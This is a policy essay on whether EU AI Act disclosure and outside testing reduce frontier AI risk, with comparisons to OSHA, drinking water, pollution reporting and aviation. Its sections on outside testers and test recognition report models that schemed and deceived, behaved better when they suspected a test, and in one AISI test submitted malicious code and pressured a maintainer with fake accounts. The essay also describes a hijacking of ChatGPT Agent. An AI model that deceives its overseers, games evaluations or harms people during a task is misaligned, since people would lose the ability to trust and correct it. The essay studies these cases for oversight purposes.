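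So far there isn't much evidence for either view. The EU is pursuing a pact while enforcing the Act, which counts against the idea that one replaces the other. But the most relevant international step of the autumn was an incident hotline between the United States and China, which Amodei credits to the White House and which didn't need European law. The Code looks more useful as a source of ready-made procedures than as a reason for either country to negotiate.

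A monitoring body would face the same problem as the AI Office unless the United States and China let it into their labs, and they would need an incentive to do so. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models one possible bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because both sides do better by keeping it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between leader and follower is the right size.

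### Chips

Some non-frontier states have much more leverage over the race than the AI Act provides, because chipmaking depends on their companies. The Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Japanese companies supply specialised materials and equipment, South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips. Withholding any of these would affect how much computing power a lab can get, long before it has a model to report on.

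The Netherlands and Japan already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment to China, partly at America's request. Using such restrictions against American labs would be harder, because the Dutch company ASML uses American components in its machines and the Netherlands depends on the United States for its defence. The restrictions would also work slowly, because chips already in data centres would keep working.

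In Armstrong's model, restricting China widens the American lead, which lets the leader be more careful, but it probably also increases enmity, which has the opposite effect. If the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the leader's safety stays at 0.4. Amodei wants to keep the export controls while cooperating with China on safety, which makes sense if the cooperation keeps enmity down. His plan also depends on American labs using the extra lead to take precautions, which no export rule requires.

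## How disclosure and outside testing can reduce risk

Even if European rules do little to slow the race between labs, they could make each lab more careful. They might force a lab to settle difficult questions early, bring in outside testers who find faults, or inform people who have more power over the lab than EU regulators do. They might also start habits that spread to other countries. Some evidence supports each of these effects, but most of it comes from steps labs took that no European law required.

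### Deciding in advance

It is best to decide what would make an AI model too dangerous before anyone has built it and wants to sell it. A safety framework puts that decision in writing. For example, one of OpenAI's thresholds for AI that improves itself is a leap as big as the one from its o1 model to o3, made in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and kept up for several months. A threshold this specific would make it hard for OpenAI's managers to deny that the company had crossed it. The threshold concerns training and internal deployment, because OpenAI would cross it through its own research.

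Most frameworks are much vaguer. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best answer to each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The researchers work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write the third-ranked framework (from G42, in the United Arab Emirates), but they published their reasons for all 780 scores.

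Companies scored worse on measures against loss of control, the risk that matters most here, with a median of 6%. No company set a measurable standard for its safeguards, such as requiring that attempts to bypass them succeed less than 1% of the time. Companies did better at describing how they would decide whether to go ahead, with ten of the twelve getting at least half marks. So a reader can usually learn how a company would make the decision, but rarely which test result would lead it not to go ahead.

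There was no clear improvement after the EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025. xAI revised its framework that August and Google DeepMind in September, and Stelling and colleagues found that both had weakened some of their commitments. xAI dropped its promise of outside testing of its safeguards. DeepMind had given a doubling of the pace of AI research as an example of a dangerous speed-up, but removed that figure. It also began allowing itself to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors. Both companies have signed the Code's safety chapter. They may have tightened their internal rules while simplifying the public ones, but outsiders can't tell.

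The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent. In July, seven experts used public evidence and a survey to grade nine companies on an American school scale. The table combines some of their grades with the earlier framework scores.

| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | Framework score, 2025 | Framework grade, July 2026 | Overall grade, December 2025 | Overall grade, July 2026 |
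|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B− | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C | C |
| Meta | No | 21% | C− | D | D+ |
| xAI | Yes | 16% | D | D | F |
| DeepSeek | No | None published | F | D | F |
| Mistral | Yes | None published | F | Not graded | F |

Meta, which refused to sign the Code, was the only company whose overall grade rose from the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). Mistral signed the Code and came last. The grades are a bit subjective, and the institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, added two measures of harm between editions, so part of the decline may come from tougher criteria. Plans for controlling very advanced AI improved slightly. No company scored above a D for them in the previous edition, and by July Anthropic and OpenAI had reached D+.

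The law seems to have made the documents longer. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. But it also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if a model came close to a danger threshold. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause unilaterally, but it explained why at length, which is better than deleting the promise quietly.

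The main objection to relying on frameworks is that a lab can rewrite its own rules when they become inconvenient. The best counterexample is OpenAI's slowdown of Astra in August 2026, though the Hugging Face scandal had given the company other reasons to be careful.

The Code is most likely to improve companies' frameworks on corporate governance. Banks have long used risk officers and internal auditors, so labs can adopt them without new science. The median company scored zero for having a dedicated risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero for internal audit. The Code requires signatories to assign four jobs, which the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists as overseeing risk, owning it, monitoring it, and providing assurance that the system works. The AI Office can check whether somebody holds each job much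 more easily than it can check whether a model is safe.

Outsiders can't grade the Model Reports that labs send to the AI Office, because the reports are confidential. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that even the AI Office misses the judgements behind the results. Labs decide what "safe" means, which tests are conclusive, and when to stop testing. Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would require labs to disclose what they chose without requiring any particular answer. This would make labs easier to compare, though a lab could still disclose a bad choice and stick to it.

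### Outside testers find real faults

The evidence for outside testing is better, because testers have found specific faults that labs then fixed.

In July 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on the web for its user. The testers found two new security flaws. By combining them with a trick for hijacking the agent, they succeeded about half the time in taking control of the computer it was using. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025).

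The same article describes work by the UK's AI Security Institute on safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded to some of them by changing its software or retraining the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers had access that ordinary users don't have, including versions of the models with fewer safeguards.

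The most relevant case for loss of control is from May 2025. Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and found it schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against using it even inside the company. Anthropic said this version had a fault that the company later fixed. Some of Apollo's test scenarios were extreme, so the model might never have behaved this way in normal use. Even so, Apollo, an outside tester, gave advice on training and internal deployment while Anthropic could still act on it.

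The labs agreed to these tests voluntarily, mostly before the AI Act's duties applied, so none of the tests resulted from European law. The case for the Code is that it could make such testing routine at labs that would otherwise not invite outside testers.

However, outside testers are often less independent than they sound. The Future of Life Institute found that almost no company lets outsiders properly review its safety evaluations, and that some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, offer to pay their testers. According to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), DeepMind's testers chose their own methods, but company staff rated how serious the findings were and wrote the reports. Publicity may not help either, since *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that media backlash could lead assessors to soften their conclusions or developers to hide information.

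Outside testing can also happen too late. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how outside testing relates to internal use, and it admitted that the testing had finished only after a period of broad use by staff. Tests scheduled this way can reduce misuse after release, but they can't reduce risk during the first weeks of internal deployment.

### Models that recognise a test

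A model that detects it is being tested may behave better than usual. In about a year, this has gone from a theoretical concern to a practical difficulty.

In September 2025 Anthropic reported that in about 13% of transcripts from one set of automated tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had voiced suspicion that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this suspicion, the model sometimes misbehaved more. By February 2026 Apollo had declined to give a formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6. It had seen no serious misalignment in early tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo considered the result weak evidence.

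An accident at the UK's AI Security Institute shows how hard test results can be to interpret. During a test in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that when researchers replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were in a test, so Anthropic may have made them safer or made them better at spotting the institute's scenarios.

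The accident counts against outside testing in another way, because the tester caused it. The institute had left internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It says nobody was harmed, but a law that requires more people to test dangerous models without safeguards creates more chances for this kind of mistake.

A model's awareness that it is being tested does the most damage to tests for hidden goals, because those tests are meant to show what the model does when it thinks nobody is checking. It does much less damage to tests of safeguards. If a tester gets a model to write out instructions for making a pathogen, the safeguard has failed, whether or not the model thought it was being tested. So outside testing is currently much better evidence about misuse than about loss of control.

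### Who can use the information

Disclosure is more useful if it reaches somebody who can act, and the clearest example so far is the White House's response to Anthropic's Mythos model. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that the model could find thousands of software flaws by itself, and restricted who could use it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the Trump administration, which had opposed AI regulation, then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June was only voluntary. But the government's testing centre signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and the administration used export controls in June to block foreigners from two Anthropic models.

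There was a lot of government activity in those three months, and it affected release in a way that Brussels couldn't have. But Anthropic had disclosed the danger voluntarily and publicly. A European rule would matter more for a lab that kept quiet, but only if the AI Office could share what it learned with Washington.

Publication also helps people with no official power check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking California's SB 53. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it treated as highly capable at hacking, and the group said the company had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods, but conceded that the framework's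 wording was ambiguous.

The Midas Project could make this accusation only because the framework was public. If the framework had been more precise, OpenAI could not have answered the accusation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that California has no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That prediction was fair, though scrutiny from watchdogs is still better than no scrutiny.

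Courts can also use disclosures, and California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack presumably draws on OpenAI's detailed account. That might make other labs less frank, unless the law requires them to report.

There is less evidence that disclosure leads insurers and investors to push labs to be safer. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG and two other insurers had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some policies. This suggests that insurers find AI hard to price. Better disclosure might fix that, but for now they are seeking to limit coverage instead of pushing labs to be safer. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* predicts that safety reports will become normal in fundraising and acquisitions. If so, a lab that cut corners on safety might have to pay more for capital, which would be one of the few ways disclosure could affect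 the race.

Disclosure and outside testing don't work well for internal deployment, because outsiders can't complain about a model they don't know exists. Staff have to raise concerns instead, and they are badly protected. Of the nine companies in the July index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy.

### Labs have become less open

The best measure shows that labs were getting less open, at least up to the end of 2025. If disclosure rules were working through public pressure, labs should be getting more open.

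*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including ones on training data, computing power, risk testing and use. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40, close to the 2023 average of 37. Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*. OpenAI lost 14 points and Mistral 37, while Anthropic and Google lost only five or six.

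Some of this drop comes from changes in measurement. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI, which scored 14. But they also found cases where a company stopped disclosing information it used to publish, which the changes in measurement don't explain.

Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher on this index than the rest. The difference was mostly in areas such as usage policies, which have little to do with catastrophe, and the signatories may have been more open to begin with. The index is also a somewhat unfair test of the EU's rules, which had applied for only about four months. Under those rules, companies give information mainly to the AI Office, so a lab could disclose more to the regulator even as it told the public less.

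Labs have also published safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and took about three weeks to publish a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits. Sixty British politicians later accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. OpenAI never published one for GPT-4.1, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. A race would produce delays like these, since a lab in a hurry can finish its safety report after the launch.

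Google and xAI both did better that November, publishing safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 at or near launch. The AI Act's duties, which had begun in August, may have helped, and so may the companies' embarrassment over earlier releases.

A more basic complaint is that even reports that arrive on time can mislead. One reviewer for the July index accused companies of "safety-washing", or marketing their products as safer than rivals' when the difference is marginal for the largest risks. A regulator who reads a well-written report might be reassured without good reason. This is a serious problem for loss of control, where the tests behind the report are weakest. The complaint is weaker against reports that outsiders can check, which is a good reason to publish more of them.

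### Did Europe's rules shape America's?

A European rule would be more useful if American states copied it, because states can regulate labs directly. Fine writes in *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks* that California "followed suit" after the AI Act, as it had with privacy law. The timing is consistent with this, since the EU's Code of Practice came out in July 2025 and SB 53 became law that September.

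The EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 both borrowed heavily from the labs. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and sixteen promised to do so at the Seoul summit in May 2024. While the EU was drafting the Code, *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* matched its safety commitments to passages that over a dozen companies had already written. Brookings says that much of SB 53 codifies what large companies already claimed to do. California also had its own expert study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and an order by President Biden inspired the state laws' high compute thresholds.

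The similarity between the laws is therefore weak evidence of European influence. The influence between American states is much clearer. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act before SB 53 became law, but the governor then negotiated amendments that brought the act closer to California's law (Gluck 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). IAPP's *The new frontier* calls this the "Sacramento Effect". Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026) credits SB 53 with inspiring the laws in New York and Illinois.

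The Illinois law, signed in July 2026, goes further and requires an independent audit of a lab's safety practices. No other American jurisdiction does this, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. California and New York had considered mandatory outside checks but dropped them. In New York, CCIA, a tech industry lobby group, used the EU's AI Act to argue for doing less, complaining that some legislators wanted audits that went beyond it.

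The best evidence of European influence on company policy is that Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its worldwide framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that the Code makes signatories assess, and the American state laws don't cover it, so DeepMind seems to have applied the European list worldwide. OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary framework in April 2025 and now covers its European duties in a separate framework.

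The Code is also spreading through templates. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is drawn primarily from the Code, is a model text that any company can copy for free. A small lab in a country with no AI law could adopt European practice by using it, without giving EU rules much thought.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI went further than any of these laws requires by giving outside evaluators a continuing role inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describe the arrangements.

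| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | Mid-November 2026 |
| Who | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each group |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto reports | The groups publish independently |
| What the lab can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information; it can also ask for delays |

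Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. Such access could help with all three risk drivers. Months before a Model Report is due, someone with an employee's access can see what a lab rewards in training and which unreleased models it uses. They might also notice if a deadline was leaving too little time for safety work. But bank examiners work for the government, while METR is there at Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish. METR's October assessment shows that even narrow redactions can remove most of the interesting evidence.

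The two labs probably agreed to host outside evaluators more to protect their reputations than to comply with the law. The Code requires outside evaluation of each model, but it does not require evaluators to be based at the lab. Both labs made their announcements within about four months of the Hugging Face attack, when they badly needed outsiders to vouch for them. American politics probably contributed too, because the White House Accord of 29 September included outside auditors and Congress was discussing government evaluators inside labs. The AI Office asked labs in August how much access they gave outside evaluators, which may have added some pressure, but neither lab is known to have acted because of it.

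Habits like this can outlast the rule or the panic that started them. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but the government's testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic survived, and the testing centre has since signed three more companies. The order's compute threshold also remains in state law. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) now goes beyond voluntary testing and calls for compulsory government tests before the most advanced models are released.

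The abandoned promises to pause are the obvious counterexample. Testing is cheap for a lab and makes it look responsible, while a pause loses it money and possibly its lead, so it isn't surprising that labs kept testing but dropped their promises to pause. The labs are still making new promises. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse reported on 4 December that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia had signed ten voluntary principles for responsible development.

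Some politicians want to make access compulsory while the labs are cooperating. In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of legal powers to access models and the lack of controls on internal deployment. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside frontier labs, according to Martino Lena. The EU could make accepting such a team a condition of selling in Europe. Until such a law passes, Anthropic and OpenAI can ask their evaluators to leave.

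## What disclosure laws achieved in other industries

For decades, governments have made companies disclose unsafe workplaces, contaminated water and pollution, so economists have had time to measure the effects. Some of these laws worked surprisingly well. For AI, the reasons they worked matter more than the size of the effect, because a confidential report to Brussels is very different from a story in a local newspaper.

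### Naming employers that broke safety rules

In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers it had caught breaking safety rules. Most regional offices issued a release if the penalties came to at least $40,000, and the rest used a cutoff of $45,000. OSHA didn't announce these cutoffs, so employers couldn't plan around them. An employer with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, except that it was far more likely to end up in the news.

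Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, isolated the effect of publicity by using the penalty cutoff above which OSHA issued press releases. After a press release, similar workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations, according to a summary by the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association (*Regulation by shaming*, 2020). They also had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve the same effect as one press release.

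Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'* (2020) explains how the figure of 210 inspections was calculated. In the three years after a release, OSHA inspects about 311 workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles, and finds about 30% fewer violations there. An ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected workplace by 48%. A release therefore has the same effect as roughly 311 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or 194, inspections. The published 210 presumably uses unrounded figures. The estimate is sensitive to the method, since Johnson's 2017 draft gave "at least 40".

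Publicity led employers to improve where unions were strong, but not where they were weak. According to Johnson's 2022 slides, the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers. The likely explanation is that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, which required some bargaining power.

Edwin Foulke, a former head of OSHA, told Safety+Health that too many things affect injuries for anyone to credit a press release. The cutoff deals with that objection fairly well. Foulke also complained that an employer with a hundred small violations might never get a press release, even if its workplace is more dangerous than one with a single large penalty. That complaint is harder to answer.

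The policy was also easy to stop. The first Trump administration dropped it, and Humber's *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price* notes that OSHA's press releases stopped after 16 January 2025. OSHA's *News Releases* page shows that the agency was naming employers again by the summer of 2026.

### Water reports that few people read

In 1993, a parasite in Milwaukee's water made about 400,000 people ill and killed more than 50, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group that studies disclosure laws. Three years later, Congress required water suppliers to write an annual report for their customers, listing contaminants and any violations of federal limits. Suppliers serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report, while those serving 500 or fewer only had to provide it on request.

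*The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 drinking water suppliers in Massachusetts and found that the larger ones, which had to mail their reports, cut violations by 30% to 44%. *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022) examined the whole country and found that health-related violations fell by about 33% and stayed lower for at least four years.

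Customers probably had little to do with the suppliers' response. Nearly all the suppliers are local monopolies, so unhappy households couldn't switch. Suppliers responded about as much regardless of their customers' income or politics. Nationally, it made little difference whether a supplier mailed its report or provided it only on request. The American Prospect complains that the reports are too complex for consumers to understand. Baker and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that suppliers found problems by measuring and writing up their own performance, then fixed them. They couldn't test this because they had no data on what happened inside the suppliers.

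If this is right, it is the most encouraging result here for the EU, because a lab could learn from writing a Model Report even if no EU official read it. But a frontier lab that already tests its models heavily has less to learn this way than a small-town water supplier. The benefit should be greatest at labs that would otherwise test very little.

Baker and colleagues also looked for signs that suppliers had reduced one danger by increasing another, and found none. Extra disinfectant kills bacteria but creates by-products that may cause cancer, so a supplier could have reduced the violations that worry customers most by committing more of the other kind.

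The 33% estimate is less certain than it looks. Every supplier had to start writing some kind of report in the same year, so the estimate depends heavily on comparing violations before and after, and the same law also changed other rules. Auditors found that states correctly reported only 76% of health-related violations to the federal government. Earlier research had found suppliers sampling strategically to avoid detecting violations, and some may have done so here too.

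### Factories that report their own pollution

Since the late 1980s, American factories have had to report how many pounds of certain toxic chemicals they release each year. The government publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases fell a lot, and people often cite the inventory as an example of disclosure working.

*Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared factories' emissions reports with readings from government air monitors, which didn't always show reductions similar to those reported. The paper also checked the first digits of the reported numbers against Benford's law, a pattern in many natural data sets in which about 30% of numbers start with a 1 and under 5% start with a 9. The monitor readings roughly followed the pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid didn't, which suggests that the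 factories weren't estimating those emissions accurately. Lead reporting later became more accurate, according to *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahren, Iverson and colleagues, 2014).

Factories could also improve their reported figures without making anyone safer. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) notes that some merely changed how they estimated their chemical releases, and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were possibly more toxic. The paper still concludes that manufacturers reduced their releases overall.

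The EU's AI rules have the same weakness because labs report on themselves. Researchers could check the pollution reports because someone other than those reporting owned the monitors. The closest equivalent in AI is an outside evaluator, who normally depends on the lab for access to the model.

### The case against mandated disclosure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that disclosure laws usually fail because the method depends on a series of unlikely steps. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it honestly and clearly, and ordinary people have to read it, understand it and make a better decision. These steps almost never all happen. *More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014) says that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

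Their main examples are loan terms, medical consent forms and the small print in contracts, which all go to people facing an unfamiliar choice, often in a hurry. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* replies that these examples leave out many cases where disclosure seems to work. The water reports are a good example, because they seem to have worked without customers doing much.

Most of their argument doesn't apply to a Model Report, whose readers are specialists paid to understand it. But they also warn that disclosure can displace better regulation, because passing a law about documents is easier than solving the problem, and that warning applies to AI at least as well as to mortgages.

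### What the successful laws had in common

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) reviews the research on eight American policies and concludes that disclosure works only when somebody reads the information and can act on it, and when what they do affects the company.

| Disclosure | Verdict | What helped or got in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Highly effective | Investors react, which affects share prices and managers' pay |
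| Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Diners see the grade at the door, and restaurants notice when they leave |
| Mortgage lending by race and area | Highly effective | Campaigners and regulators use the data when banks want to merge |
| Nutrition labels | Moderately effective | Many shoppers struggle to interpret them |
| Toxic releases | Moderately effective | Home buyers rarely see the figures, but campaigners do |
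| Chemicals at work | Moderately effective | Workers understood only about 60% of the data sheets in one study |
| Deaths after heart surgery | Ineffective | Most patients rely on their doctor's advice instead |
| Factory closures | Ineffective | The 60-day notice comes after the company has decided |

These verdicts depend on the quality of the studies behind them. The best-known result is a fall in food poisoning after Los Angeles introduced restaurant hygiene grades, but later researchers attributed the fall largely to an earlier salmonella outbreak in the region.

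Mortgage disclosure is the most relevant success. Hardly any borrowers looked at the data, but a few skilled readers were enough for disclosure to work, because banks needed regulators' permission to merge and were very sensitive to criticism when they applied.

### Applying the conditions to a Model Report

Hardly anyone outside the AI Office reads a Model Report. Fung, Graham and Weil wouldn't count it as the kind of disclosure they studied, which has to reach a broad audience. They contrast such disclosure with early factory laws that made employers report injuries to the government but not to workers. Disclosure to a small audience can still work, as the mortgage case shows, but no campaigners or journalists read the reports alongside the AI Office's few dozen safety specialists.

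A report that arrives on launch day also comes too late, like the 60-day notice of a factory closure, because the company made the important decisions long before. The report could still influence the next model.

The AI Office can respond to what a lab discloses by demanding changes or restricting sales in Europe, but it lacks the advantage that bank regulators had, because a lab doesn't need its permission to launch.

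Customers don't get the report, and switching to another lab wouldn't protect them if they did. A diner who avoids a dirty restaurant avoids its food poisoning, but a company in Munich that drops a reckless lab is just as exposed to a pandemic or a loss of control as it was before. So the market pressure that made restaurant grades work would be weak for catastrophic risk, even if customers had perfect information. A customer might still leave because a careless lab also seems likely to leak data or sell an unreliable product.

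A fine or a recall would get a lab's attention, but a private exchange of letters with Brussels mostly occupies its lawyers. The OSHA study suggests that the lab's own staff may be the best source of pressure. Skilled AI researchers are scarce and can easily find other jobs, so they have the kind of bargaining power that made publicity work in strongly unionised areas. A public statement that their employer had broken a safety duty might give them grounds to use that power, which confidential reports don't.

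The EU could therefore copy OSHA and publish short notices naming labs that break the rules, while keeping technical details secret. A notice would be worth far fewer than 210 inspections, because that figure depends on having hundreds of similar workplaces nearby. If ten rival labs reacted as those employers did, a notice would be worth 10 × 0.30 ÷ 0.48, or about six inspections, which would still be helpful because a press release costs so little.

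Some of the pressure can come from inside the company. Fung, Graham and Weil report that when chief executives had to sign their firms' toxic pollution reports, some said it made them focus on their total pollution for the first time. At OpenAI, one team saw agents misbehaving weeks before the Hugging Face attack, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage didn't know about it. A reporting duty that forces companies to pass such information to their leaders could be valuable even if the AI Office never replied to the reports.

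### Where the comparison breaks down

All of these studies could count harms or violations. Baker and colleagues had 12 years of data on more than 46,000 water suppliers. Nobody can run a similar study on AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. Researchers can only count events that might be connected to catastrophe, such as escapes from test environments, and a lab could reduce those without reducing the risk of catastrophe.

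The water and workplace laws also publicised violations of externally set limits. A supplier whose water contains too much of a contaminant has broken a federal rule and must say so in its report. The Code of Practice lets each lab write its own criteria, so a report can describe a dangerous model without recording any violation. A frontier model may also behave better when it is being tested, a problem that doesn't arise when testing water for bacteria.

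The harms and the regulator were also local. Workers and neighbours had an obvious reason to complain about a dangerous plant, and OSHA could send someone to inspect it. But OSHA and its state counterparts inspect less than 1% of the 8 million workplaces they cover each year. The AI Office oversees only a few frontier labs, so it could in principle examine all of them closely.

### Aviation

Aviation is a better comparison for AI in some ways, because its disasters are rare and its products are complicated. It also has a protected way to report near misses and independent investigations that cover products still in testing, both of which the EU's AI rules lack.

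In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines' pilots. The American government set up a confidential reporting system in 1976 and had NASA run it, since pilots were reluctant to confide in the agency that could suspend their licences. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA removes names from the reports and shares the lessons with the whole industry.

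The Code of Practice has no equivalent, so if one lab discovers that its agents can escape through a common piece of software, its rivals may learn about it from an accident, as United's rivals did.

Accident investigators also examine products that are not yet on sale. In April 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a test flight in New Mexico, killing all four people on board, more than a year before regulators certified the model. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is separate from the aviation regulator, investigated. It found that Gulfstream had set the take-off speeds too low, had not properly examined two earlier incidents in which the jet rolled unexpectedly, and was working to an aggressive schedule. A similar investigation of an AI lab would cover training mistakes, ignored warnings inside the company and competitive pressure. After the Hugging Face attack,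 outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI at the company's invitation.

It is hard to say how much these arrangements contributed to aviation's safety record. Engines, radar and training all improved over the same decades, and there is no comparison group of countries that had modern aircraft but no investigators. The board can't order anyone to follow its recommendations, and it relies on manufacturers for technical help.

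Aviation also shows that a foreign regulator can matter. After a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, China and the EU grounded the aircraft before the United States did. Boeing redesigned the flight control software for every airline, and the European regulator did its own review before letting the plane return, about two months after the United States had. But the EU acted only after 346 people had died in the two crashes. It also had more leverage over Boeing than it has over an AI lab, because an airliner that can't land in Europe is worth less to airlines everywhere, whereas a European ban on an AI model doesn't affect how well the model works elsewhere.
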